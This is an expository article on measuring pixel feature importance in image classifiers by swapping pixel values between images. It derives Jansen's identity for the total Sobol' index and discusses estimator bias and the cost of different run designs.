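# Estimating feature importance in image classifiers by swapping one pixel with its value from another image

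## Image classifiers, input features and feature importance

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores through a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use many parameters that were adjusted during training on labelled examples. Running a network is easy, but it is hard to work out from its parameters why it gives a particular image a high score for "7". Feature importance measures assign each input value a number that indicates how much the output depends on it.

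One of these measures comes from swapping pixels between images. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) applied it to networks that classify small colour images of objects. This extended Hoyt and Owen's (2020) work on handwritten digits in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*.

### The classifier as a function

Measuring feature importance only requires treating the classifier as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of scores.

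Hoyt and Owen used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and each pixel has one brightness value, which they scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the function has 784 inputs. They trained their network on 60,000 of the images, and it classified 98.5% of the other 10,000 correctly. Hahn and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes of object. These images are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so there are 3,072 inputs.

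A feature is one of these input numbers, written x_j. In a grey image, each feature is a pixel. In a colour image, each feature is one colour channel of a pixel, so changing a single feature might make a pixel redder without changing its green or blue values.

The classifier returns scores for any 784 numbers, including random speckle that looks nothing like a digit. Real digits fill very little of the space of all possible grids. Hoyt and Owen describe real images as lying on or near "a very small manifold", roughly a thin curved sheet within that space.

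### Logits, probabilities and the loss

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size and either sign. A step called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all. With z_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability,

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

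Training needs one more quantity, the loss, which is large when the classifier does badly. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an image with a single correct label, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Here are all three quantities for an invented classifier with three classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
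| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Loss if this is the true class | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Changing one pixel usually changes every number in the table. To say how much the pixel matters, we have to pick a single number, g(x), and measure how much it changes.

The choice affects which pixels look important. Adding 3 to every logit in the table leaves the other two rows unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that a pixel that raises all the logits by the same amount therefore looks important when importance is measured on a logit, but has no effect on the probabilities. Two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities whose logits respond quite differently to the same pixel. The networks would then get different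 importance rankings even though they classify every image the same way.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities for this reason, but make an exception for some gradient-based methods, because the slope of a probability tends to vanish as the probability nears its limit. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), the question "remains debated", and most of the explanation methods it considers use logits. The paper also gives a formula for Grad-CAM, a common way of drawing heat maps over images, in which the map made from a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's logit map and the logit maps of the other classes. A logit map for "boxer" therefore shows what raises that class's score, while a probability map shows what separates it from the other classes.

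Hoyt and Owen avoided choosing by analysing all ten logits and all ten probabilities separately. Softmax has a large effect on how strongly pixels seem to interact. Hahn and colleagues wanted one figure per network, so they used the loss on the true class, which depends on every logit and is the quantity that training reduces. This requires a correct label for every image, and a change in g(x) is then a change in the classifier's error, which differs slightly from a change in its prediction.

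### Important where, and to what?

A pixel near the edge of the grid might matter a lot for the few digits whose strokes reach it and hardly at all for the rest. A local measure of importance scores the pixel separately for each image, while a global measure gives it one score for the whole collection. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out that averaging turns most local measures into global ones. Pixel swapping fits this pattern, since each swap concerns one image and the average over many swaps is a global measure. The average cannot show whether a pixel matters a little in every image or a lot in a few.

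A second ambiguity causes more trouble. A feature can be important to the model, meaning that the model's output depends on it, or important in the world, meaning that it carries information about what we want to predict. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. Someone who was refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist who fits a model to gene measurements only uses the model to learn about the genes.

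Chen and colleagues compared two versions of an importance measure called the Shapley value. The first breaks the correlations between features, and the second respects them. In the loan case, changing the features that the first version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the second ranked highest. In the gene case, where they had simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, the second version recovered more of those 40 genes. Oddly, the second version can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The second version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features that the model does use.

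Conversely, a model can depend on a feature that has nothing to do with the target. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features that are always equal and a target unrelated to either. The model predicts the first feature minus the second, which is always zero on real data. Shuffling the first feature among the examples makes the difference nonzero and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

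*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) divides feature importance more finely, into dependence of the function, statistical association, gain in predictive accuracy and causal effect. Pixel swapping measures the first. Ewald and colleagues note that measures built on the variance of a model's output use only the prediction function and ignore the correct labels. Using the loss as the output brings in the correct label, but the result still describes one particular network and its errors. If leaf pixels turn out to matter for the label "cabbage butterfly", we learn something about the classifier, and perhaps about the photographs it was trained on, but little about butterflies.

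### How pixel values vary together

Swapping takes its replacement value from a randomly chosen image, so the result depends on how pixel values vary across the collection. Suppose that the collection has 100 images and that only two pixels matter, A and B, each either dark (0) or bright (1):

| | B dark (0) | B bright (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark (0) | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A bright (1) | 10 | 30 | 40 |
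| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination occurs. The totals at the edge give the marginal distributions. For example, A is bright in 40% of all images. A single row or column gives a conditional distribution. A is bright in 75% of the images where B is bright (30 of 40) and in about 17% of those where B is dark (10 of 60).

Two pixels are independent if learning the value of one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. These two pixels are not independent. If they were, and had the same totals, they would both be dark in 36 images, both be bright in 16, and differ in the remaining 48. These counts give the product distribution, in which each pixel follows its own marginal distribution independently of the other.

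The expectation of a distribution is its long-run average, which is 0.4 for A. The variance is the average squared distance from the expectation, which is 0.24 for A. The variance of A falls to about 0.19 among images where B is bright and to about 0.14 among those where B is dark, because knowing B removes some of the uncertainty about A. The total index, the standard sensitivity measure related to pixel swapping, is an average of conditional variances like these, taken for the classifier's output.

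Each swap keeps B in one of the 100 images and replaces A with its value from another image picked at random. The new value follows the marginal distribution of A and does not depend on B. Over many swaps, the share of images in which A and B differ rises from 20% to about 48%. Drawing the new value only from images with the same B would have kept the share at 20%. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that these two ways of replacing features give the same results only when the features are mutually independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so the two methods can give different results for them.

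Even when pixels are independent, a pixel's own association with the output can be a misleading measure of its importance. Raskutti and colleagues use the "exclusive or" function, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If both inputs are fair coin flips, the output is 1 half the time whatever the first input is, so the first input on its own has no association with the output. But changing the first input while holding the second fixed always changes the output. The two inputs affect the output only jointly, which is an extreme case of what statisticians call an interaction. Swapping detects this interaction because it changes one input and keeps the other fixed.

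### Gradients and finite changes

The most familiar way to measure how a function responds to an input is to take its derivative. The gradient of a classifier is the list of its derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the slope of the output as that feature moves infinitesimally from its value in a given image. Neural network software computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass, which is one reason gradients are popular.

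The gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which engineers call saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In the terms used by Raskutti and colleagues, the input is irrelevant at that point but still relevant to the function as a whole.

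Real classifiers saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tests this on Inception, a large image classifier, by scaling the pixel intensities of thirty randomly chosen photographs up from zero. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class flattened once the pixels reached about a fifth of their real brightness. Activity in the network's intermediate layers flattened as well, so softmax was not the only cause.

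The effect of a finite change is the difference in the classifier's output between two pixel values some distance apart. Many methods take the second value from a fixed reference, often an all-black image. With a black reference, replacing a black pixel changes nothing, so black pixels always score zero. Pixel swapping instead uses a value the pixel actually takes in another image, called the donor.

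The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. If a corner pixel is black in every image of a collection, every donor supplies the same black, so the finite change is always zero, even though the classifier may well have a steep slope there. Someone worried about tampering would want to know the slope, but zero seems the better answer for describing how the classifier behaves on that collection.

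Finite changes can also miss important features when those features duplicate each other. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network that adds two inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so both appear unimportant when changed one at a time. Averaging over many images helps, because a donor value of 1 does change the output in an image where both inputs are 0, but the average still understates the pair's joint effect.

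The swapping method replaces one pixel's value in an image with its value in another image picked at random, leaves every other pixel unchanged, and measures how much a chosen output of the classifier changes. The pixel's importance is half the average squared change over many pairs of images.

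## How one swapped pixel leads to a sensitivity index

Halving the average squared change makes the result equal to the total index, a measure that engineers and statisticians were already using to study computer simulations. The proof takes only a few lines once the notation is defined.

Take an image x and one of its features, x_j. Write r for the values of all the other features, so that the image is the pair (x_j, r). Swapping in the value from a random donor image x′ gives the image (x′_j, r). The finite change is the output on the new image minus the output on the original:

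φ_j = g(x′_j, r) − g(x_j, r).

For example, if the logit for "7" is 5.2 on the original image and 4.9 after the swap, the finite change is −0.3 and half its square is 0.045.

All the results below assume that the features are independent, so that images follow the product distribution. Real pixels are not independent, but the assumption keeps the theory simple because a swapped image then has the same distribution as the originals.

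### Splitting the output into main effects and interactions

The total index comes from a way of splitting a function into parts, called the functional analysis of variance or functional ANOVA. It works as follows:

1. Average the output over all images. This gives the mean, g_0.
2. Fix one feature, say x_1, at some value and average the output over all the others. The difference between this average and g_0 is the main effect of x_1 at that value, written g_1(x_1).
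3. Fix two features and average over the rest. Subtract the mean and the two main effects. What remains is the interaction g_12(x_1, x_2), the part of the output that depends on the pair and is not a sum of separate effects.
4. Do the same for every group of three features, then four, and so on, each time subtracting all the parts that belong to smaller groups.

The last part, which involves every feature at once, is whatever is left over, so the parts always add up to g exactly.

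Suppose that an image has only two pixels, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the output is g = x_1 + x_1x_2. The four possible images are equally likely:

| x_1 | x_2 | Output g | Mean | Main effect of x_1 | Main effect of x_2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

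The output averages 1 when x_1 is +1 and −1 when x_1 is −1, so the main effect of x_1 is x_1. The output averages 0 for either value of x_2, so x_2 has no main effect and influences the output only through the interaction, x_1x_2.

Every part except the mean averages to zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) uses this property to define the decomposition. The property implies that the parts are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different parts averages to zero. For any two different parts, some feature appears in one but not the other. As that feature varies and the rest stay fixed, one part is constant and the other averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero.

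Orthogonality allows us to split the variance. The variance of the output, σ², is the average of (g − g_0)². Multiplying out the square gives the squares of the individual parts and the products of different parts, and the products average to zero. With three features, this leaves

σ² = σ_1² + σ_2² + σ_3² + σ_12² + σ_13² + σ_23² + σ_123²,

where each term on the right, called a variance component, is the variance of one part. In the two-pixel example, the main effect of x_1 has variance 1 and the interaction has variance 1, which add up to the variance of g: (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2.

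This argument requires the features to be independent. It varies one feature over its marginal distribution while holding the others fixed, which matches how the images vary only if that feature's distribution doesn't depend on the others.

The components depend on the distribution of the features as well as on the formula for g. Suppose x_2 is +1 in 90% of images instead of half. Its mean rises to 0.8, so the main effect of x_1 becomes 1.8x_1, with variance 3.24, and the interaction becomes x_1(x_2 − 0.8), with variance 0.36. Interactions now account for a tenth of the variance instead of half, although the classifier is the same.

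### First-order and total indices

A function of d features has 2^d components. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, that is about 10^236, too many to compute one by one. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs, therefore summarises the components with two numbers per feature.

The first-order index of x_j is the variance of its main effect. It is also the amount by which the variance of the output falls, on average, once we learn the value of x_j. The total index, τ_j, is the sum of all the variance components that involve x_j. With three features,

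τ_1 = σ_1² + σ_12² + σ_13² + σ_123².

The total index also has a definition that doesn't mention the decomposition. Fix every feature except x_j, compute the variance that remains in the output, and average over all the ways of fixing the others:

τ_j = E[Var(g | r)], or in full E[Var(g | all features but x_j)].

The two definitions agree because, when r is fixed, the parts that do not involve x_j are constant and contribute no variance. The parts that involve x_j average to zero over x_j, so the variance over x_j is the average of the square of their sum. Averaging over r as well removes the products of different parts, again by orthogonality, and leaves the sum of their variances.

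Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, called the first-order index the main-effect variance and the total index the all-effects variance. The total index is at least as large as the first-order index because it adds non-negative interaction terms to it. The two are equal when x_j does not interact with other inputs. Dividing either index by σ² gives a proportion of the output variance, and these normalised versions are called Sobol' indices.

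Hahn and colleagues misprint the total index in their equation 6 as Var(E[g | r]), the variance that the other features explain by themselves. In the two-pixel example, this formula would give x_1 an index of 0, because the output averages 0 for either value of x_2. The output is 2x_1, with variance 4, when x_2 is +1, and it is always 0 when x_2 is −1. The correct index is the average of these two variances, which is 2. The error is only in the printed formula, since both their explanation of it and the finite-change formula they use to compute their results describe the right quantity. In a later paper that shares an author with theirs, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) correctly describe the index as the part of the variance that remains after fixing all features but one.

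For a classifier, the total index is usually more informative than the first-order index. In the example, the first-order index of x_2 is 0, so ranking pixels by it would discard x_2 even though changing x_2 always changes the output. Sobol′ makes the same point with a mixture in which x_1 and x_2 are the amounts of two chemical elements. Both first-order indices may be small and the interaction between x_1 and x_2 large, which suggests that compounds containing both elements matter.

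The total index cannot miss a feature in this way. It is zero only if the output never varies with x_j for any values of the other features that actually occur. The words "that actually occur" matter for pixels such as the always-black corner mentioned earlier, whose total index is zero.

### Why half the squared change equals the total index

The definition of τ_j involves the variance of the classifier's output across images that agree in every pixel but one. Jansen showed that each term of the average needs only two of these outputs.

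Fix the other features at r. Let A = g(x_j, r) be the output on the original image and B = g(x′_j, r) the output after the swap. With r fixed, A depends only on the original value of the feature and B only on the donor's. These two values are independent draws from the same distribution, so A and B are as well. They therefore have the same mean and the same average square, and the average of their product is the product of their means:

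E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] + E[B²] − 2E[AB]
= 2E[A²] − 2(E[A])²
= 2 Var(A).

Half the expected squared difference is thus the variance of the output with r fixed. Averaging over r gives Jansen's identity:

½ E[φ_j²] = E[Var(g | r)] = τ_j.

The factor of one half is there because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

The proof uses independence to show that A and B have the same distribution. The donor's value always follows the marginal distribution of x_j. The original value comes from an image in which the other features equal r, so it follows the conditional distribution given r. The two distributions are the same if x_j is independent of the other features. If they differ, A and B can have different means and variances, and the second line of the calculation no longer follows from the first.

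In the two-pixel example we can check the identity by listing every possible swap. The donor's value equals the original value half the time, and then nothing changes. The table shows what happens in the other half:

| Original image (x_1, x_2) | Output | Change after replacing x_1 | Change after replacing x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| (−1, +1) | −2 | +4 | +2 |
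| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −2 |

For x_1, the squared changes are 16, 0, 16 and 0, which average 8. Including the swaps that change nothing lowers the average to 4, and half of that is 2. For x_2, every squared change in the table is 4, so the average over all swaps is 2, and half of that is 1. These results match the totals from the variance components, σ_1² + σ_12² = 2 for x_1 and σ_12² = 1 for x_2.

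The identity also lets us bound the error from freezing a pixel. Suppose we set x_j to one donor value in every image and use the resulting outputs in place of the real ones. For a given r, the best constant guess is the average output over x_j, and its mean squared error is Var(g | r). A frozen value also gives a constant guess for each r, so its mean squared error over all images is at least the average of Var(g | r), which is τ_j. By Jansen's identity, the error averaged over randomly chosen donor values is exactly 2τ_j. The excess over τ_j is therefore never negative and averages τ_j, so it can reach 2τ_j for at most half of the donor values. Sobol′ proves the resulting theorem that the error of a randomly frozen model is less than three times the total index with a probability of at least one half. If a pixel has a tiny total index, we could therefore usually freeze it at its value from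 a random image without changing the output much.

### When the output is only a label

So far g could be any number, such as a logit. Many users only see the label that the classifier settles on, and for them the index has a simpler meaning. Let g be 1 if the predicted digit is 7 and 0 otherwise. A swap can then change g by −1, 0 or +1, and the squared change is 1 when the swap flips g and 0 when it does not. The average squared change is therefore the probability of a flip, and

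τ_j = ½ × P(the swap flips the label).

If swapping a pixel creates or removes a prediction of 7 in 2% of cases, the pixel's total index is 0.01. A swap that turns a predicted 3 into an 8 doesn't count, because g is 0 both before and after. If errors of every kind matter, g could instead be 1 when the predicted digit is correct. The index would then be half the probability that a swap turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

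We can check this reading by computing the variance. Suppose that, with the other pixels fixed, a share p of the possible values of x_j gives the label 1. The original and donor values then give different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the label's variance, p(1 − p). The variance is largest at p = ½, so the total index of a 0/1 label never exceeds ¼, and with independent features no pixel can flip the label in more than half of all swaps. Both inputs of the "exclusive or" function reach this limit, because each is a fair coin flip that a swap changes half the time, and every change flips the output.

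Theoretical computer scientists call the same quantity influence. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* defines the influence of an input as twice the probability that the output changes when that input is redrawn at random. The factor is 2 instead of ½ because the paper's labels are −1 and +1, so a flip changes the output by 2, and the square of that change is 4. The paper explains that it redraws the input instead of switching it to its opposite because redrawing also makes sense for inputs with more than two values. This applies to a grey pixel, which has no opposite value but can be redrawn from its distribution.

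The probability that a random swap flips the label differs from the probability that some replacement value could flip it. *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces* defines both kinds of influence and notes that one can be much larger than the other. For example, suppose a classifier returns 1 only if a certain pixel is pure white, which is the case in 1% of images. Every image has a value of that pixel that would flip the label, so the second probability is 1. But a random swap flips the label only about 2% of the time, and the total index is about 0.01. The second probability is the relevant one for deliberate tampering, because an attacker can choose the value.

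### The lost sign and the surplus in the sum

Squaring the finite changes discards their direction. In the two-pixel example, raising x_2 from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2 if x_1 is +1 and lowers it by 2 if x_1 is −1. Raising x_1 never lowers the output. The total indices of 1 and 2 do not show this difference. Similarly, a map of total indices for the digit 7 cannot show whether ink at a given pixel counts for or against a 7.

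To recover the direction of a feature's effect, we would have to keep the individual changes and check whether brighter donor values tend to go with higher outputs. Averaging the changes without squaring them would not recover it. Under independence, the original and swapped images have the same distribution, so their average outputs are equal and the average finite change is zero for every feature.

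The square also gives large changes extra weight. A pixel that changes the output by 10 in one swap out of a hundred, and has no effect in the others, gets the same total index as a pixel that changes it by 1 in every swap. If we averaged absolute changes instead, the second pixel would score ten times as high as the first. However, squaring ties the measure to the variance, and average absolute changes do not split into main effects and interactions in the same way.

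Normalised total indices can sum to more than 1, so they are not shares of the output variance. In the example, the total indices sum to 3 but the variance is 2, because the interaction between x_1 and x_2 counts once for each of them. In general, a component that involves k features is counted k times, so the sum equals the variance if there are no interactions and exceeds it otherwise. Dividing the sum by the variance gives the mean dimension, a measure of how much the features interact. Steele (1986), in *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics*, had already proved that the sum is at least the variance when the inputs are independent and share one distribution. His result is that the variance of any function of such inputs is at most half the sum of the expected squared changes from replacing the inputs one at a time.

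For example, the Sobol′ test function multiplies eight factors, each depending on one input that is uniform between 0 and 1. Two factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six range only from 0.75 to 1.25. The normalised first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two important inputs and 0.021 for each of the others. They add up to about 0.78, so interactions account for the remaining 22% of the variance. The total indices, calculated from the same formula, are about 0.50 for each important input and 0.04 for each of the others, and add up to about 1.24.

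The surplus matters when we want the importance of a whole region, because adding up the total indices of its pixels counts the interactions within the region more than once. To avoid this, we can swap all the region's pixels together, taking their values from one donor. Jansen stated his results for groups of inputs of any size, and the proof above works unchanged if x_j stands for a group that is independent of the other inputs. For a colour image, we could swap a pixel's red, green and blue values together to get one index for the pixel.

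*Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions* (2016) gives bounds on such a group index for functions of 0/1 inputs. When two groups are merged, the index of the merged group is at least as large as either group's index and no larger than the sum of the two. In the two-pixel example, swapping both pixels replaces the entire image, so the group index is the full variance, 2. This equals the index of x_1 alone and is less than the sum of the two pixels' indices, 3.

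### Where the identity came from

The decomposition is older than sensitivity analysis. Hoyt and Owen trace it to Wassily Hoeffding, who used it in 1948 to study a class of statistical estimates, and to Ilya Sobol', who arrived at it in 1969 while working on numerical integration. *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance* (Efron and Stein, 1981) made it well known among statisticians. The jackknife estimates the variance of a statistic by leaving out one observation at a time, and Efron and Stein used an ANOVA-like decomposition to show that these estimates tend to be too high.

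In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990, published in English in 1993), Sobol' turned the decomposition into a tool for studying models. He proposed a way to estimate from random samples how sensitive a function is to any group of input features. He later wrote that the indices were "more or less evident" and that the real advance was an algorithm that needs only values of the function. The algorithm averages products of outputs from pairs of inputs that agree in some features and differ in the rest, so it doesn't need to compute any of the decomposition's 2^d parts.

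A few years later, Homma and Saltelli (1996) introduced the total index for a single input in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*. They called it the input's "total effect", which includes its interactions with other inputs. They estimated it by subtracting the variance that all the other inputs explain from the variance of the output.

Jansen's 1999 paper replaced the subtraction with the average of half the squared differences. The formula is named after him, but Sobol′ credits earlier versions of it to a 1994 paper by Jansen, Rossing and Daamen and a 1982 paper by Šaltenis and Dzemyda, and describes his own theorem as a slight generalisation of theirs. Sobol′ also compared the formula with the older method based on products of outputs and found that, for the total index, the estimate from squared differences never has a larger variance.

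## Estimating the indices from a set of images

Jansen's identity turns the total index into an average over random swaps, so we can estimate it from a sample of swaps. Hahn and colleagues give a procedure that needs only a trained classifier and a set of images, plus their labels if the output is the loss:

1. Draw r pairs of images at random from the set. One image in each pair is the original and the other is the donor.
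2. Run the classifier on every original and record the output.
3. Choose a feature x_j. In each original, replace the value of x_j with the donor's value and leave the other features alone.
4. Run the classifier on each modified image and subtract the output on the original. This gives r finite changes.
5. Square the finite changes, average them and halve the result.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other feature, with the same pairs.

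Suppose five swaps of one pixel change a logit by −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.4. The squares of these changes add up to 0.26 and average 0.052. The estimated index is half that average, 0.026. Dividing it by an estimate of the output's variance gives the normalised index.

The procedure takes both the background and the replacement value from real images. Hoyt and Owen instead generated images in which all 784 pixels were independent, so they had to choose a distribution for each pixel. They tried 13 options: coin flips between black and white, uniformly random greys, the values each pixel takes across all the images, and the values it takes in images of one particular digit. The theory of the total index holds exactly for such images, but they lack the continuous strokes of real digits because neighbouring pixels no longer agree. The procedure above requires no choice of distribution, and each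 modified image differs from a real one in a single feature. But if the features are correlated, step 5 estimates the substitution index τ′_j, which differs slightly from the total index. It is half the expected squared change when the original is a real image and the replacement follows the feature's marginal distribution.

As a check, Hahn and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three independent inputs. The function's normalised total indices add up to 1.24. Over 20 repetitions, their estimates of this sum averaged 1.241, with a standard deviation of 0.0066. Even with about 200 examples for both training and estimation, the result was close to 1.24. Images are harder because they have thousands of features and many swaps barely change the output.

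### Small biases in the formulas

Hahn and colleagues' printed formula divides the sum of squared changes by 2(r − 1), whereas step 5 divides it by 2r. For independent pairs, the expected sum is 2r times the index, so their formula's estimate is too high on average by a factor of r/(r − 1). The excess is 25% in the example with five swaps and 0.005% with the 20,000 finite changes they used for their image classifiers.

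The r − 1 probably comes from an earlier version of the formula. Hahn's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models* (2022), subtracts the average finite change before squaring. This gives half the sample variance of the changes, for which r − 1 is the right divisor. With independent features, the true average change is zero, so both versions estimate the total index. With correlated features, the average change may not be zero, and the thesis version is then smaller than the substitution index by half the square of that average. The difference is probably small for a single pixel.

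Hahn and colleagues also give a version that uses every possible pair. It pairs each of the r images with every other image as donor, and averages half the squared change over all r(r − 1) pairs. This average is a U-statistic, which means it averages a function of a fixed number of observations over every way of choosing that many different observations from a sample. The ordinary sample variance is another example, because it equals the average of half the squared difference over all pairs of observations.

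A U-statistic is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples of images equals the quantity it estimates. Each combination here consists of two independently drawn images, so half its squared change has the right expectation. Many combinations share an image, which correlates their errors, but correlations do not affect the expectation of an average. With 10,000 colour images, however, using every pair would take about 100 million swaps per feature and 300 billion in total, some 5,000 times as many as with 20,000 pairs. The extra swaps would also add limited precision, because they all reuse the same 10,000 images.

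Normalising the estimates, by dividing them by the estimated output variance, makes them biased. Hahn and colleagues describe their all-pairs estimate of the mean dimension as unbiased, but their formula leaves out this division, so the claim holds only for the sum of the unnormalised indices. If an index is 1 and the variance is 2, the normalised index is 0.5. If our estimate of the variance is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, it is right on average, but the ratio averages (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67. This bias shrinks as the number of images grows, but the ratio can be far off when the output hardly varies. Hoyt and Owen obtained a mean dimension of 4,109 for the probability of the digit 1 on uniformly random greys, although a function of 784 pixels cannot have a mean dimension above 784.

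Jansen's formula is a good default for estimating the total index. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compares it with several others while randomly varying the test function, its number of inputs, the number of runs and other settings. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for approaching the true values. *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2020) proposes a symmetrical formula that swaps the feature in both directions between the two members of a pair. With the same number of model runs, it was more accurate than Jansen's for normalised indices above about 0.55, but had no clear advantage for smaller ones. A single pixel will rarely account for half the variance of a classifier's output, so swapping in one direction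 seems sufficient.

### What the runs cost

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so 20,000 pairs require about 61 million runs of the network on modified images (20,000 × 3,072), plus 20,000 runs on the originals.

This is feasible on one graphics card. Hahn reports that a variant swapping transformed pixel values took 29 minutes for the small network LeNet-5, 2 hours 55 minutes for the much deeper ResNet-101, and 6 hours 49 minutes for DenseNet-121. The code printed in the thesis could be faster. For each pair of images, it runs the network on the 3,072 modified originals and on 3,072 opposite hybrids, in which every feature except one comes from the donor, but it doesn't use the outputs for the hybrids. Skipping them would save about half of the runs.

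Swapping the red, green and blue values of a pixel together gives a coarser analysis, with 1,024 groups instead of 3,072 features, but reduces the number of runs from 61 million to about 20 million.

### Three ways to arrange the runs

Each finite change is a difference between two outputs, and one output can serve in several differences. Hoyt and Owen compare three designs, where N is the number of finite changes per feature and d the number of features:

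| Design | Original used for each swap | Number of runs | Runs for N = 100,000 and d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A new image every time | 2Nd | 156.8 million |
| Radial | One image shared by all d features | N(d + 1) | 78.5 million |
| Winding stairs | The image produced by the previous swap | Nd + 1 | 78.4 million |

The procedure of Hahn and colleagues is radial, since it compares all the modified versions of an image with the same original. Winding stairs instead replaces the first feature, keeps the new value, replaces the second feature in the resulting image, and so on, comparing each output with the one before. Hoyt and Owen mostly use a truncated form that starts again from a new image after d swaps, which takes N(d + 1) runs.

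The naive design needs about twice as many runs as the others, but the errors in its estimates for different features are independent. In the radial design, an original image with an unusually high output can inflate the squared changes for all d features at once. This matters when we add up the indices to get the mean dimension, because the variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of terms. With 784 features there are 306,936 pairs, so even weak correlations can outweigh the benefit of fewer runs. The naive design is more efficient if the radial design's variance is more than about twice as large.

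Which design wins depends on the function. Hoyt and Owen first consider an additive function, which is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Replacing one feature then changes the output by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so sharing an original creates no correlation between features. They prove that the naive, radial and truncated winding-stairs estimates of the sum all have the same variance,

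(1/N) × Σ_j (2 + κ_j/2) σ_j⁴,

where σ_j² is the variance of the part that depends on x_j. The kurtosis, κ_j, measures how prone that part is to extreme values, and is zero for a normal distribution. The naive design is therefore about half as efficient as the other two. Winding stairs without restarts does worse than the truncated form, because each new value takes part in two successive changes of the same feature, first as the replacement and later as the value replaced. For normally distributed parts, this raises the variance by about 50%.

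Hoyt and Owen's second case is a product of d independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. A large value of one feature magnifies the effect of swapping any other, so a single extreme original produces many large squared changes. They calculate that the radial design's variance is about 2d/3 times the naive design's. The radial design needs about half as many evaluations, so its efficiency is about 3/d of the naive design's.

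That figure is wrong because the paper's covariance formula multiplies the subtracted term by fourth moments instead of squared second moments, and its sum of the covariances counts each pair of features twice. With the paper's moments, the correct covariance for each pair of features is (4 × 3^(d−2) − 1)/N, which makes the variance ratio about 4d/9 and the relative efficiency about 4.5/d. The conclusion hardly changes, because with 784 features the radial design would still need about 170 times as many runs as the naive one for the same precision. Truncated winding stairs does much better because images from steps that are far apart share fewer values. By the same calculation, its variance is about 7/3 of the naive variance when d is large, with half as many runs.

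Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Hoyt and Owen compared the designs on their digit classifier with N = 100,000, for all ten logits and all ten probabilities, drawing pixel values from the pooled images and from the images of each digit. The radial design always had a higher variance than the naive one. For the logits, its variance was always less than twice as high, so it was still more efficient, but there were some exceptions for the probabilities. Truncated winding stairs had a lower variance than the radial design in every comparison, and Hoyt and Owen recommend it for this problem.

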